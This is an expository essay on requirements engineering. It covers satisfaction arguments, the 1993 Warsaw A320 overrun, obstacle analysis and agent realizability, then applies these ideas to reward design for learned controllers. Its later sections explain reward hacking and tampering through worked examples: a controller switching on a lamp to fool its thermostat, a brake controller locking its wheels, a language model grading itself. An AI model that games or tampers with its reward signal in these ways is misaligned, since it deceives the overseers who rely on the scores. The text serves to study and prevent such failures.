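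Jackson uses two terms from grammar to distinguish kinds of statement. An indicative statement describes what is true whatever the machine does, such as the 8 inches of travel. An optative statement describes what should be true, such as the car stopping level with the floor. Requirements and specifications are both optative, but a specification may mention only shared phenomena, and its conditions may depend only on the past of those phenomena. *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's essay on Jackson's work, adds that engineers can negotiate or weaken a statement about what should happen, but not a fact such as the stopping distance of a lift.

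### The satisfaction argument

Jackson writes the relation between the three kinds of statement as

$$E,\, S \vdash R.$$

If the world has the properties in $E$ and the machine meets the specification $S$, then the requirement $R$ holds. The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ can be deduced from $E$ and $S$ with no further knowledge of the world. Engineers therefore have to write down every fact about the world that they rely on.

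Van Lamsweerde calls this a satisfaction argument and divides $E$ into two parts:

$$\{SPEC,\, ASM,\, DOM\} \models Req.$$

$DOM$ contains domain properties, which always hold (laws of nature, for example), and $ASM$ contains assumptions, which may fail. Some are expectations about people and devices, for example that drivers press the accelerator when they want to start. Others are hypotheses about conditions of use, for example that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees. In the four-variable model, $Req$ corresponds to REQ and $DOM$ to NAT, while the claims in IN about the sensors become assumptions.

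The premises must also be consistent with one another, because anything follows from a contradiction. If they are consistent and the deduction is valid, the formula also helps diagnose failures. When the machine meets its specification but the requirement still fails, at least one assumption or supposed domain property must be false.

### Reverse thrust, from the runway to the wheel pulse

After landing, an airliner slows down partly by reverse thrust, which redirects engine exhaust forwards. It should be available on the runway and locked in the air. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, start from a simplified goal for the runway:

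$$\text{MovingOnRunway} \Rightarrow \circ\,\text{ReverseThrustEnabled} \qquad (G1)$$

The arrow means "in every state, if the left side holds, so does the right", and the circle means "in the next state". The autopilot software cannot take on this goal because it has no direct access to whether the plane is moving on the runway. Letier and van Lamsweerde therefore look for something that can stand for the motion, and choose the turning of the wheels. This replaces G1 with an assumption and a new goal:

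$$\text{MovingOnRunway} \Leftrightarrow \text{WheelsTurning} \qquad (Ass)$$

$$\text{WheelsTurning} \Rightarrow \circ\,\text{ReverseThrustEnabled} \qquad (G2)$$

The software cannot monitor the wheels directly either, so they repeat the step with the electrical pulse from a wheel sensor:

$$\text{WheelsTurning} \Leftrightarrow \text{WheelsPulseOn} \qquad (G3)$$

$$\text{WheelsPulseOn} \Rightarrow \circ\,\text{ReverseThrustEnabled} \qquad (G4)$$

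The wheel sensor can be responsible for G3 and the autopilot for G4. G4 is now a specification, since it refers only to what the software can sense or set. Ass and G3 are accuracy assumptions, meaning assumptions that an indicator matches the quantity it stands for.

The satisfaction argument follows the same steps in reverse. If the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning (Ass), so the pulse is on (G3), so reverse thrust is available in the next state (G4). This uses only one direction of each equivalence. The other direction matters for keeping the reversers locked in the air, which G1 does not require. If a wheel were still spinning after take-off, a controller satisfying G4 would unlock the reversers in flight without violating G1.

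On a wet runway, a film of water can lift a plane's tyres off the surface, which is called aquaplaning. The plane then slides, and its wheels may not turn. If they don't, Ass is false, although the sensor correctly sends no pulse and the software correctly leaves the reversers locked. G1 fails even though G3 and G4 hold.

### The accident at Warsaw

The textbook example comes from an accident on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Van Lamsweerde suggests that designers may have implicitly assumed that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway, but the documents on the accident describe a more complicated failure.

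The official inquiry, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives a separate condition for each of the three braking devices:

| Device | Condition for use on landing |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
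| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed on both main landing gears above 80% of a computed reference speed |

Elsewhere, the same document gives 72 knots as the threshold for the brakes. According to this table, the reversers did not depend on the wheels turning. Their accuracy assumption was that the aircraft is on the ground exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each.

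Air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they flew about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right main gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the pilot tried the brakes, but they did not work. The flight recorder did not register the left main gear touching down until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

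During those seconds the wings were still carrying most of the aircraft's weight. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at 149 knots, lift supported 49.5 tonnes and only 9.3 tonnes rested on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers takes at least 12.6 tonnes. At 136 knots, the airspeed when the left gear registered, the load on the wheels had reached 17.6 tonnes. Spoilers would have destroyed the lift and put weight on the wheels much sooner, but the system would not extend them until the wheels carried enough weight.

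The spoilers' alternative condition, wheel speed, did not help. Leyman argues that the light load, worn tyres and flooded runway made the tyres aquaplane, so the wheels did not reach the required speed. The designers had combined two signals with an "or", which protects against the failure of either one alone, but at Warsaw the high landing speed contributed to both failures.

Once the left gear registered, the spoilers took two seconds to extend fully and the reversers five seconds to reach full power. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

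Leyman's account of the reversers differs from the Main Commission's official one. He writes that they could also deploy with one main wheel on the ground and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. If he is right, aquaplaning helped to delay the reversers, roughly as the textbook describes. In the official account, aquaplaning affected the wheel brakes and the spoilers' second condition, but lift and the aircraft's bank kept the reversers locked.

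The textbook version also treats several braking devices as one and a delay as a complete failure, and it leaves out the crew. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, including continuing to land with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit when they could have gone around for another attempt. It listed the aircraft's braking logic and a gap in the operations manual as contributing factors.

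Leyman's model estimates that, under the actual conditions but without the embankment, the aircraft would have stopped 3,160 metres from the start of the runway. Starting the braking devices as soon as one main gear and the nose gear were down would have reduced this to 2,745 metres. Keeping the original braking logic but limiting the extra airspeed at a height of 50 feet to 20 knots instead of 29 would have reduced it to 2,700 metres. Either change alone would have stopped the aircraft on the runway, though only just. Leyman concludes that looking for a single cause isn't useful.

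These differences affect the history of the accident more than the logic of the example. In both versions, the software follows its conditions correctly while the aircraft is on the runway without full braking. The Main Commission found the aircraft serviceable and noted that the crew could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers. It recommended that Airbus study a way to use these devices in an emergency even when the conditions are not met.

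The accident also shows how hard it can be to define "on the runway". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on a paper by Zave and Jackson, uses "designation" for an informal description of what a formal term refers to in the environment. "On the runway" could include or exclude an aircraft with one main wheel touching it. The crew apparently believed that both gears were down, but the braking logic used a stricter test. A formula containing "MovingOnRunway" does not settle such cases until someone writes the designation.

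In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin analysed the braking description in the pilots' manual and found ambiguous conditions and several names for the same quantity. Where a variable represents a condition in the environment, he recommends adding a second variable, with the prefix "sensed-", for what the system senses. "Touchdown" and "sensed touchdown" can then have different values, as they did at Warsaw.

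### The handbrake and the search for obstacles

Van Lamsweerde's running example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the driver wants to start. A computer can't sense a wish, so the design uses a series of indicators:

$$\text{DriverWantsToStart} \leftrightarrow \text{AccelerationPedalPressed}$$

$$\text{AccelerationPedalPressed} \leftrightarrow \text{MotorRaising}$$

$$\text{MotorRaising} \leftrightarrow \text{motor.Regime} = \text{'up'}$$

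"MotorRaising" means that the engine speed has risen by a set amount above its neutral level, and "motor.Regime" is the variable that the software reads. The specification is that the software sets the brake control to "off" when this variable is "up". If we also assume that "off" physically releases the brake, it follows that the brake comes off whenever the driver wants to start.

But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts. On a hot day, this rise in engine speed might release the handbrake while the driver is sitting in a parked car with no intention of leaving, even though the sensor and the software are both working correctly. This is the reverse of the aquaplaning example, where the signal is missing although the plane is moving.

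Engineers can look for such cases before anyone builds the car. In obstacle analysis, they negate an assumption or goal and search for circumstances that would make the negation true. The second assumption in the handbrake example fails if the engine speeds up while nobody is pressing the accelerator. An engineer who knows that air conditioning raises the engine speed can identify it as one way this could happen.

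Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, define an obstacle formally. A statement $O$ is an obstacle to a goal $G$, given a set $Dom$ of domain properties, if

$$\{O, Dom\} \models \neg G \qquad \text{and} \qquad \{O, Dom\} \not\models \text{false}.$$

The first condition means that the goal fails if the obstacle occurs. The second means that the obstacle is consistent with what engineers know about the domain. For example, suppose an alarm must sound if a device is running and its pressure is too low. This goal would fail if the pressure were too low and no alarm sounded while the device was both running and starting up. But if the device can never be running and starting up at the same time, this case is not an obstacle.

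After finding an obstacle, engineers ask domain experts how likely and how serious it is. Van Lamsweerde rates the air-conditioning obstacle as critical, and very likely on hot summer days. He offers two kinds of repair. One is to release the brake only when the engine speeds up and the air conditioning is off. Read literally, this would leave the brake on when a driver with the air conditioning running tries to set off. The other is to stop using engine speed and give the driver a button or a voice command. This also deals with a second obstacle in his analysis, a driver who presses the accelerator without wanting to start, although a driver could still press the button by mistake.

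Engineers who studied only the parts of the car involved in braking would probably miss the air-conditioning case. Van Lamsweerde uses it to argue that the scope of an analysis sometimes has to include features that look unrelated.

### How complete a list of obstacles can be

For reverse thrust, van Lamsweerde and Letier need only half of the accuracy assumption, that if the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning. They list three necessary conditions for the wheels to turn: the wheels must be out, not blocked, and not aquaplaning. Negating each condition gives an obstacle to the assumption: a plane moving on the runway with its wheels retracted, with its wheels blocked, or while aquaplaning.

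A set of obstacles is complete if the goal is certain to hold when none of them occurs:

$$\{\neg O_1, \dots, \neg O_n, Dom\} \models G.$$

The three obstacles pass this test if $Dom$ includes a further property, that the wheels of a plane moving on the runway always turn if they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. Otherwise the list is incomplete. Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that completeness is relative to what is known about the domain.

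The Warsaw landing shows that the extra property can be false. According to Leyman, for some time only the right main wheels and the nose wheel were touching the ground. If "wheels turning" refers to both main gears, as the wheel-speed conditions did, then a wheel held above the runway is a fourth obstacle. Engineers who accepted the extra property would have had a valid proof that their list was complete. Jackson's reason for expecting such surprises is that a general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

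Once engineers know about an obstacle, they can prevent it, make it less likely, change the goal, or give the goal to a different agent. They can also accept that it will sometimes occur and limit the damage. Leyman reports two approaches to the A320's problem. The larger A330 and A340 use a different signal to start braking, which is that one main gear and the nose gear are on the ground. He also understood from informal contacts that Airbus later introduced logic to partially reduce lift as soon as an aircraft touches down. This would keep the old signal and make its accuracy assumption true sooner.

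### When an agent can realize a goal

Obstacle analysis examines whether assumptions will hold. Letier and van Lamsweerde also needed a way to determine whether a given agent could take responsibility for a goal. Their agents may be programs, sensors, actuators or people. Each agent $ag$ monitors a set of variables $Mon(ag)$ and controls a set of variables $Ctrl(ag)$. Several agents may monitor the same variable, but only one may control it, so that agents do not interfere with each other.

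An agent's behaviour consists of a set $Init$ of permitted starting values for its controlled variables and a relation $Next$. For every history of what the agent has monitored and controlled, $Next$ gives the values it may set next. A goal $G$ is realizable by the agent if there are $Init$ and $Next$ with

$$Init \subseteq State(Ctrl(ag)),$$

$$Next \subseteq Path(Mon(ag) \cup Ctrl(ag)) \times State(Ctrl(ag)),$$

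$$RUN(ag) = HIST(G).$$

$State$ stands for the possible values of a set of variables and $Path$ for the possible sequences of those values. $RUN(ag)$ is the set of histories of the system that the agent's behaviour allows, and $HIST(G)$ is the set of histories that satisfy the goal.

The equals sign in the last line is stricter than it may look. Letier and van Lamsweerde explain it with a mine, where a pump has to keep the water level under control. A sensor monitors the level and sends a high-water signal. The pump controller monitors this signal and controls the pump's switch. Consider three possible goals for the controller:

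- When the high-water signal is on, the switch must be on in the next state. The controller can realize this goal, since it monitors the signal and controls the switch.
- When the water is high, the pump's motor must be on in the next state. The controller cannot realize this goal, since it neither monitors the water nor controls the motor directly.
- When the water is high, the switch must be on in the next state. The controller does not monitor the water, but it can make sure the goal always holds by never turning the switch off.

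The third goal shows why the definition uses an equals sign. If the definition required only that the controller never violate the goal, $RUN(ag) \subseteq HIST(G)$, a controller that always keeps the pump switched on would make the goal realizable. But the goal also allows histories in which the switch is off while the water is low, and this controller rules them out. No controller without access to the water level can allow all of these histories and still guarantee the goal, so Letier and van Lamsweerde classify the goal as unrealizable.

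The test by Patcas and colleagues in the four-variable model gives the opposite result, because "on" is right for this goal whatever the water level. The difference matters once the pump has a second goal. The controller also monitors a low-water signal, presumably so that it can switch the pump off. An always-on pump meets the high-water goal but makes any such second goal impossible. A realizable goal leaves the agent every option that the goal allows. The agent's final behaviour may still be stricter, and usually is when it has several goals.

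Checking the definition directly would mean comparing sets of histories for every possible behaviour of the agent. Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is unrealizable by an agent if and only if at least one of five conditions holds:

| Condition | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of monitorability | The goal depends on a variable that the agent neither monitors nor controls | Dispatch software must use the true location of ambulances |
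| Lack of controllability | The goal constrains a variable that the agent does not control | The same software must get ambulances moving, but their crews do this |
| Reference to the future | The right action depends on what will happen later | A crossing gate must be open if no train will arrive within a set time |
| External unachievability | Events outside the agent's control can make the goal impossible | No ambulance that could arrive within 11 minutes is free |
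| Unbounded achievement | The goal has no deadline, so the agent can put it off forever | An alarm must sound "eventually" after a patient's pulse becomes unsafe |

Reference to the future also covers goals that demand an instant reaction. If a train's doors must be closed in every state in which it is moving, a controller that reacts to movement will close them one state too late. Each condition has its own repairs. For example, a deadline deals with unbounded achievement, and a rule that keeps an ambulance free near every location would deal with external unachievability.

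When an agent cannot monitor a variable $m$, the usual repair is to introduce an accuracy goal, as in the two steps of the reverse-thrust example. Letier and van Lamsweerde replace $m$ with an image $im$ that the agent can monitor, and add the goal that $im = m$. They allow versions of this goal with tolerances and delays, since exact equality is often unrealistic.

They apply this repair to London's ambulance service. The dispatch software works from an incident form and ambulance records, not from the incident and the ambulances themselves. Its new goal, which it can achieve, is to allocate an ambulance that is suitable according to the form and the records. The control assistant who fills in the form is responsible for its accuracy. The crews, a radio operator or a tracking system, among other options, could be responsible for the ambulance records. If a record lists a busy ambulance as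 free, the software can send it to an emergency and still meet its specification.

### Rewards as requirements and specifications

The same distinction applies to the reward for a learned controller. Suppose designers train a controller to lock and unlock an aircraft's reversers. They could reward it for meeting a specification by giving it one point for every second in which the reversers are unlocked while the wheel pulse is on or locked while it is off. To reward it for meeting a requirement instead, they would replace the wheel pulse with whether the plane is moving on the runway. Either reward has to include the locked case, because a controller that never locked the reversers would earn full marks under a reward for G1 as written, much like the pump that is always on.

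The two rewards can rank controllers differently, as with the thermostat beside the lamp. When the plane is aquaplaning and there are no wheel pulses, a controller that follows the pulses keeps the reversers locked, which earns it the full first reward and none of the second. Designers need Ass and G3 to conclude that a controller trained on the first reward also meets the requirement, just as they would for a hand-written program.

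So far, the accuracy assumptions have failed because of rain, lift or air conditioning, but a controller can also make them false. Suppose the learned controller also operates the wheel brakes and is rewarded for stopping the plane quickly, and that "stopped" is computed as the absence of wheel pulses. If it brakes hard enough to lock the wheels, the pulses end at once and the plane slides on. The wheel sensor still works correctly, so G3 holds, but Ass fails because the controller has caused one of the three obstacles that van Lamsweerde and Letier listed, blocked wheels.

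The satisfaction argument is still deductively valid, but one of its premises now depends on what the controller does. Jackson's definition rules this out, since $E$ is supposed to hold whatever the machine does. He also recognises that a new system can change the world around it, and gives traffic patterns and human habits as examples that are hard to predict. $E$ should therefore describe the world as it will be once the system is operating. For a learned controller, that world depends partly on a policy that does not exist until training ends.

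Engineers who write a braking program by hand can check whether it could lock the wheels and add a rule to prevent that. For example, the A320's anti-skid system releases the brakes when a wheel's speed falls below 0.87 times the aircraft's reference speed, according to the pilots' manual quoted by Ladkin. The rule is meant to make braking efficient, but it also helps keep the wheel's speed close to the plane's.

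Designers of a learned controller cannot check the policy before training produces it, so if they want to rely on Ass from the start, it must hold for every policy that training might produce. Obstacle analysis can help if the search includes the controller's own actions along with the weather and the rest of the aircraft. If the designers find that braking can lock the wheels, they could leave the anti-skid system in charge of the brakes, so that the controller can request braking but cannot lock a wheel. They could also penalize locked wheels. But pulses can be absent either because the plane has stopped or because it is sliding, so the designers would need another source of information about the plane's speed to compute the penalty.

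## What a reward is computed from, and how maximising it can miss the intent

Before the designers of the braking controller could penalise a slide, they needed a source for the plane's speed other than the wheel pulses. The same decision arises for every learned controller, because each quantity in a reward formula has to come from somewhere. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a typical formula for heating and cooling a home:

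$$r_t = -\omega\,\lambda_E\,P_t - (1-\omega)\,\lambda_T \sum_{i=1}^{8} c(T_{i,t})$$

Here $P_t$ is the power the system draws, $T_{i,t}$ is the temperature of one of eight zones, and $c$ is the number of degrees by which that temperature lies outside 20 to 26 °C. The weight $\omega$ balances energy against comfort, and the two constants $\lambda$ only set the scale. The formula is the same whether $T$ is the temperature of a simulated room or the output of a thermometer on a real wall.

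Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish the implemented reward from the intended reward. The training process computes the implemented reward $\tilde R(o)$ from observations, while the intended reward $R^*(s)$ depends on the true state.

### Four sources of reward

| Source of the reward | What the designers have to assume |
|---|---|
| The true state, in a simulator or an instrumented laboratory | The simulated world behaves like the real one, or the laboratory's instruments are accurate |
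| The controller's own readings | The readings match the controlled variable in every state the controller can bring about |
| Separate instruments | Those instruments match the controlled variable, and the controller cannot disturb them |
| A person or learned model judging readings | The readings show what matters, and the judge interprets them correctly |

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a controller for an air-handling unit that trains on the true state of a simulator. The simulator models the building with equations for heat flow and carbon dioxide, and the reward penalises the squared distance of the zone's temperature from 22 °C. This reward is free of sensor error but still depends on how accurate the equations are. If the simulated walls hold heat better than the real ones, the controller may learn to switch the heating off too early.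 *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one controller on many simulated buildings, which makes it less dependent on any one set of equations, but only for the properties that the designers chose to vary.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller that learned to run cooling plants from their own data, without a good simulator. In two live trials it used 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controllers. The paper says occupants were as comfortable as before because BCOOLER kept measured quantities within the building managers' limits. This conclusion assumes that the sensors were accurate, but they drifted. When one chiller runs alone, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the common pipe should agree, but they sometimes didn't, and the readings jumped when someone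 recalibrated the chillers' sensors. BCOOLER learned to correct for some of this miscalibration, presumably because the plant had several sensors measuring related quantities.

Separate instruments avoid some of these problems. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, a "monitor", such as an instrument or a human supervisor, passes the reward to the agent. The paper assumes accuracy in its strictest form, with a truthful monitor that delivers either the true reward or nothing. Without this assumption, according to a footnote, the monitor could return any number.

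Two accurate instruments can also disagree because they are in different places. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a test house in which the controllers measured the indoor temperature in the return air duct, where air from the rooms mixes, and sent setpoints to the heat pump's thermostat on the assumption that it would track them accurately. If the thermostat's sensor were in a warmer spot than the duct, the thermostat would stop the heating early. A controller that kept training on the duct readings could then wrongly learn that the house was hard to heat.

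The last source is a judge. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) compares heating controllers using learned "comfort oracles", which predict whether an occupant would be comfortable. A judge can be wrong even when every sensor works. Africa and Ting cite an earlier experiment in which a robot gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object. They study the extreme case, in which a language model grades its own answer and receives the grade as its reward, so it chooses its reward directly.

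An agent may have a reason to change what a judge sees even when it shares the judge's goal. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), for example, an assistant may interfere with what a human observes to communicate something that only the assistant knows, although this destroys other useful information.

### Moving a controller from the simulator to the building

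Suppose a thermostat with memory is trained in a simulator that scores it on the room's true temperature, and it learns to correct for the heat from a lamp beside its sensor. When the lamp is on, it holds the sensor reading at 22 degrees to keep the room at 20.

If the designers install this controller in a building and stop training it, nothing computes a reward, and the controller's behaviour depends only on its readings and what it has already learned. It will keep correcting for the lamp as long as the real lamp affects the real sensor roughly as the simulated one did. If the simulated sensor had always been accurate, training would not have taught the controller to make this correction, and nobody could tell from its scores whether it pursued the room's temperature or the reading.

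If training continues in the building and the reward is computed from the thermostat's own reading, the controller is penalised for the correction it learned in the simulator. It loses points for holding the reading at 22 and none for letting the room cool to 18, so further training removes the correction. The designers would have trouble noticing, because the reward rises as the room gets colder, and they are using the reading because they have no better measurement of the room.

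A reward computed from a second thermometer on the far side of the room would keep favouring the correction as long as that thermometer stayed accurate. But separate instruments rarely cover everything. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* has the agent assume the worst about rewards it can never observe. In the paper's example, an agent avoids a path whose outcome it can't observe because the path might lead to a snake, even though it might also lead to treasure. This caution is sensible, but it does not replace the missing instrument.

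Further training on people's judgements changes the target again. If occupants rate their comfort once an hour, a controller could learn to warm the room shortly before each rating and save energy the rest of the time.

### A radiator and a lamp

In these examples, someone else switches on the lamp. Now suppose the controller can do it. The room is at 15 degrees, and reaching 20 earns 10 points. Running the radiator deducts 5 points and warms the room to 20. Switching on the lamp deducts 1 point and warms only the sensor to 20.

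| Action | Reading | Room | Score based on the reading | Score based on the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiator | 20 | 20 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Lamp | 20 | 15 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Neither | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

A controller that maximises the score based on the reading chooses the lamp, which is the worst of the three options for the people in the room. Increasing the reward for reaching 20 doesn't change that choice. If the reward were 1,000 points, the radiator would score 995 and the lamp 999.

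Past data might not reveal the problem either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy is a reward that stands in for the true one and correlates with it under some reference policy, such as the current way of running the building. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Suppose the old controller used the radiator on half of all days, did nothing on the others, and never used the lamp. The two scores in the table are equal on all of those days, so they correlate perfectly, and the old controller averages 2.5 points on each. The policy that maximises the reading's score earns −1 on the room's, so the proxy is hackable.

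Penalising use of the lamp does help. If the penalty is more than 4 points, the radiator does better on both scores. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes a similar effect in simulated tasks where agents could fill a satisfaction signal with a reset instead of doing the task. A modest penalty on the reset was enough to make them do the task again. But designers can only penalise the lamp if they know about it. Blocking one known shortcut may leave others open because, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, reward tampering is not limited to designated channels.

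### Four failures and how to tell them apart

The lamp example shows only one way a reward can miss the intent. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories of reward hacking, including specification gaming, proxy optimization, reward tampering and wireheading, but the categories overlap a good deal. For repairs, it is more useful to sort failures by where the mismatch between score and intent arises, which can be in any of four places.

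**The designers chose the wrong controlled variable.** The home-heating reward above scores air temperature. The paper acknowledges that richer measures of comfort include humidity and air speed, but its testbed has no sensors for them. Even with perfect thermometers, the controller could keep every zone at 25 degrees while the air was unpleasantly humid. In *From Data to Valves* (2026), the designers chose not to reward a unit for using less energy than its target, because a closed valve would otherwise earn reward "while comfort collapses". This could happen even with an accurate energy meter. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

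*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that some failure of this kind is unavoidable whenever an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective, because effort shifts to the dimensions being evaluated. It builds on economic research on employees whose bosses can measure only part of their job. The amount of harm depends on what the evaluation leaves out. For example, a heating controller that ignores humidity may do very well in a dry climate.

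Random sensor errors, such as electrical noise that scatters readings around the true temperature, average out over many training steps. Learners can tolerate worse errors than these. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace some of the reward samples with arbitrary values. The problem remains manageable because the samples the adversary can change are selected at random, so no state reliably receives too much reward.

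**Optimisation selects states where measurement error raises the reward.** Suppose the controller earns its 10 points for reaching 20 degrees during one hour a day, and can choose the hour. At 3 pm the sun falls on the sensor, which then reads 20 in a room at 16. The controller can earn all 10 points without tampering with the sensor, by choosing this hour and leaving the radiator off.

This can happen even if the errors average zero. Suppose 100 heating schedules are each worth 5 points, and each schedule's score includes a fixed error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will then average about 7.5 points, and all of the excess is error. Scoring each schedule 100 times would not help, because its error would be the same every time. If the error were drawn afresh each time, averaging 100 scores per schedule would cut the error's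 standard deviation to 0.1 and the excess to about 0.25 points.

The harm from selecting by a measure depends on how common very large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier results on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As selection becomes stricter, further optimisation becomes useless if the error has somewhat heavier tails than the goal. If the error's tails are heavier still, further optimisation becomes harmful because the top-scoring options are worse than average. These results assumed that the error was independent of the goal, which is often untrue. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error have light tails. For a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed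 error, they construct an example in which over-optimisation occurs.

**The agent causes the error.** The controller that switches on the lamp is the clearest example, and the braking controller that locks its wheels is another.

To tell these failures apart, designers need an accurate measurement of the room, at least for a trial period. Researchers who build test environments can arrange this in advance. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), for example, each environment has a performance function that scores the agent on the behaviour the designers wanted, and the agent never sees it.

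| Failure | What the trial shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong controlled variable | The accurate measurement confirms the high score, but people are still dissatisfied |
| Random error | In any one state, readings scatter around the true value and their average is right |
| Selection of favourable errors | The error persists in certain states whatever the controller does, and the trained controller spends more time in those states than the old one did |
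| Error caused by the agent | With the room held in the same state, the error comes and goes with the controller's action |

The last two rows are the easiest to confuse because the average error grows during training in both. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures this error as the absolute gap between proxy and true reward, averaged over the states and actions that a policy visits. An experiment can distinguish the two cases. At 3 pm, with the room at 16 degrees, briefly switching the radiator's controls on and off leaves the sensor reading about 4 degrees too high. With the room at 15 degrees and the lamp under the controller's command, switching the lamp off lowers the reading from 20 to 15.

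Watching a controller isn't enough to establish what its actions cause. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, distinguish conditioning on a value, which means looking only at the occasions when it happened to occur, from intervening, which means setting it. Logs from a running building can mislead because they only support conditioning. *From Data to Valves* found that a model built by lookup sometimes reproduced the correlation between hot rooms and open valves instead of the effect of opening a valve. A log might also show large sensor errors whenever the controller is idle, because it idles at 3 pm, when the errors are large anyway. It would take an intervention to show that idling doesn't cause them.

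Africa and Ting state the condition formally. They call an action task-focused if it affects the observation only through the state it leads to:

$$O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s').$$

The left side is the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The condition works only if $s'$ leaves out the lamp. If $s'$ includes "lamp on", then switching on the lamp affects the reading only through the state, so it counts as task-focused. The state has to describe the room and whatever else the controller is not supposed to manipulate, such as the sun.

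Designers of a simulated task can also run the experiment on the whole training process by training with and without the suspicious action. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) did this with a free reset action in a puzzle about a key and a door. The agent solved the puzzle in all 20 training runs without the action and in 4 of 20 with it.

### What an agent can learn from corrupted rewards

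An agent might be expected to work out for itself that some of its rewards are wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues examined when this is possible. Their corrupt reward Markov decision process adds one element to the ordinary kind:

$$\mu = \langle \mathcal S, \mathcal A, \mathcal R, T, \dot R, C\rangle .$$

The states $\mathcal S$, actions $\mathcal A$, possible rewards $\mathcal R$ and transition probabilities $T$ are as before. A dot marks the true reward $\dot R(s)$. The corruption function $C_s$ converts the true reward of state $s$ into the reward that the agent observes, marked with a hat:

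$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged elsewhere. The model treats all four failures, including the boat that circles in the lagoon, as a difference between $\hat R$ and $\dot R$ in some states.

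"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures success by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. It proves a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy can suffer.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is $C_s(1-x)$. The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and must behave the same way. Over $t$ steps, its true returns in the two worlds add up to $t$. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest true returns possible in the first world, and let $G$ be the agent's true return there. Its regret is $M - G$ in the first world and $G - m$ in the mirror world. These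 add up to $M - m$, so at least one is no less than $(M - m)/2$. Choosing the first world to maximise $M - m$ gives the theorem.

Suppose the robot's reward appears to be 1 per step in the shower and 0 per step baking cakes. Either these rewards are accurate, or both are corrupted and the true values are reversed. Over 100 steps, a robot that always showers loses nothing in the first case and 100 in the second. A robot that divides its time equally between the two loses 50 in either case, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

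Everitt and colleagues recognise that their assumptions are extreme, and they use the result as a reason to specify what kinds of corruption can occur. The result is unsurprising because observed rewards carry no information about true ones if any corruption is possible. It is also a worst-case result. An agent that initially believes sensors are usually right could do well in most real buildings.

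The agent in this model sees the state perfectly but doesn't know what its designers want. In the heating example, it would know that the room is at 15 degrees with the lamp on, but not whether people prefer it that way. By contrast, an engineer who has written down the requirement "the room is at 20 degrees" knows the true reward function but is uncertain about the temperature. The theorem limits what an agent can learn about a goal from its rewards alone.

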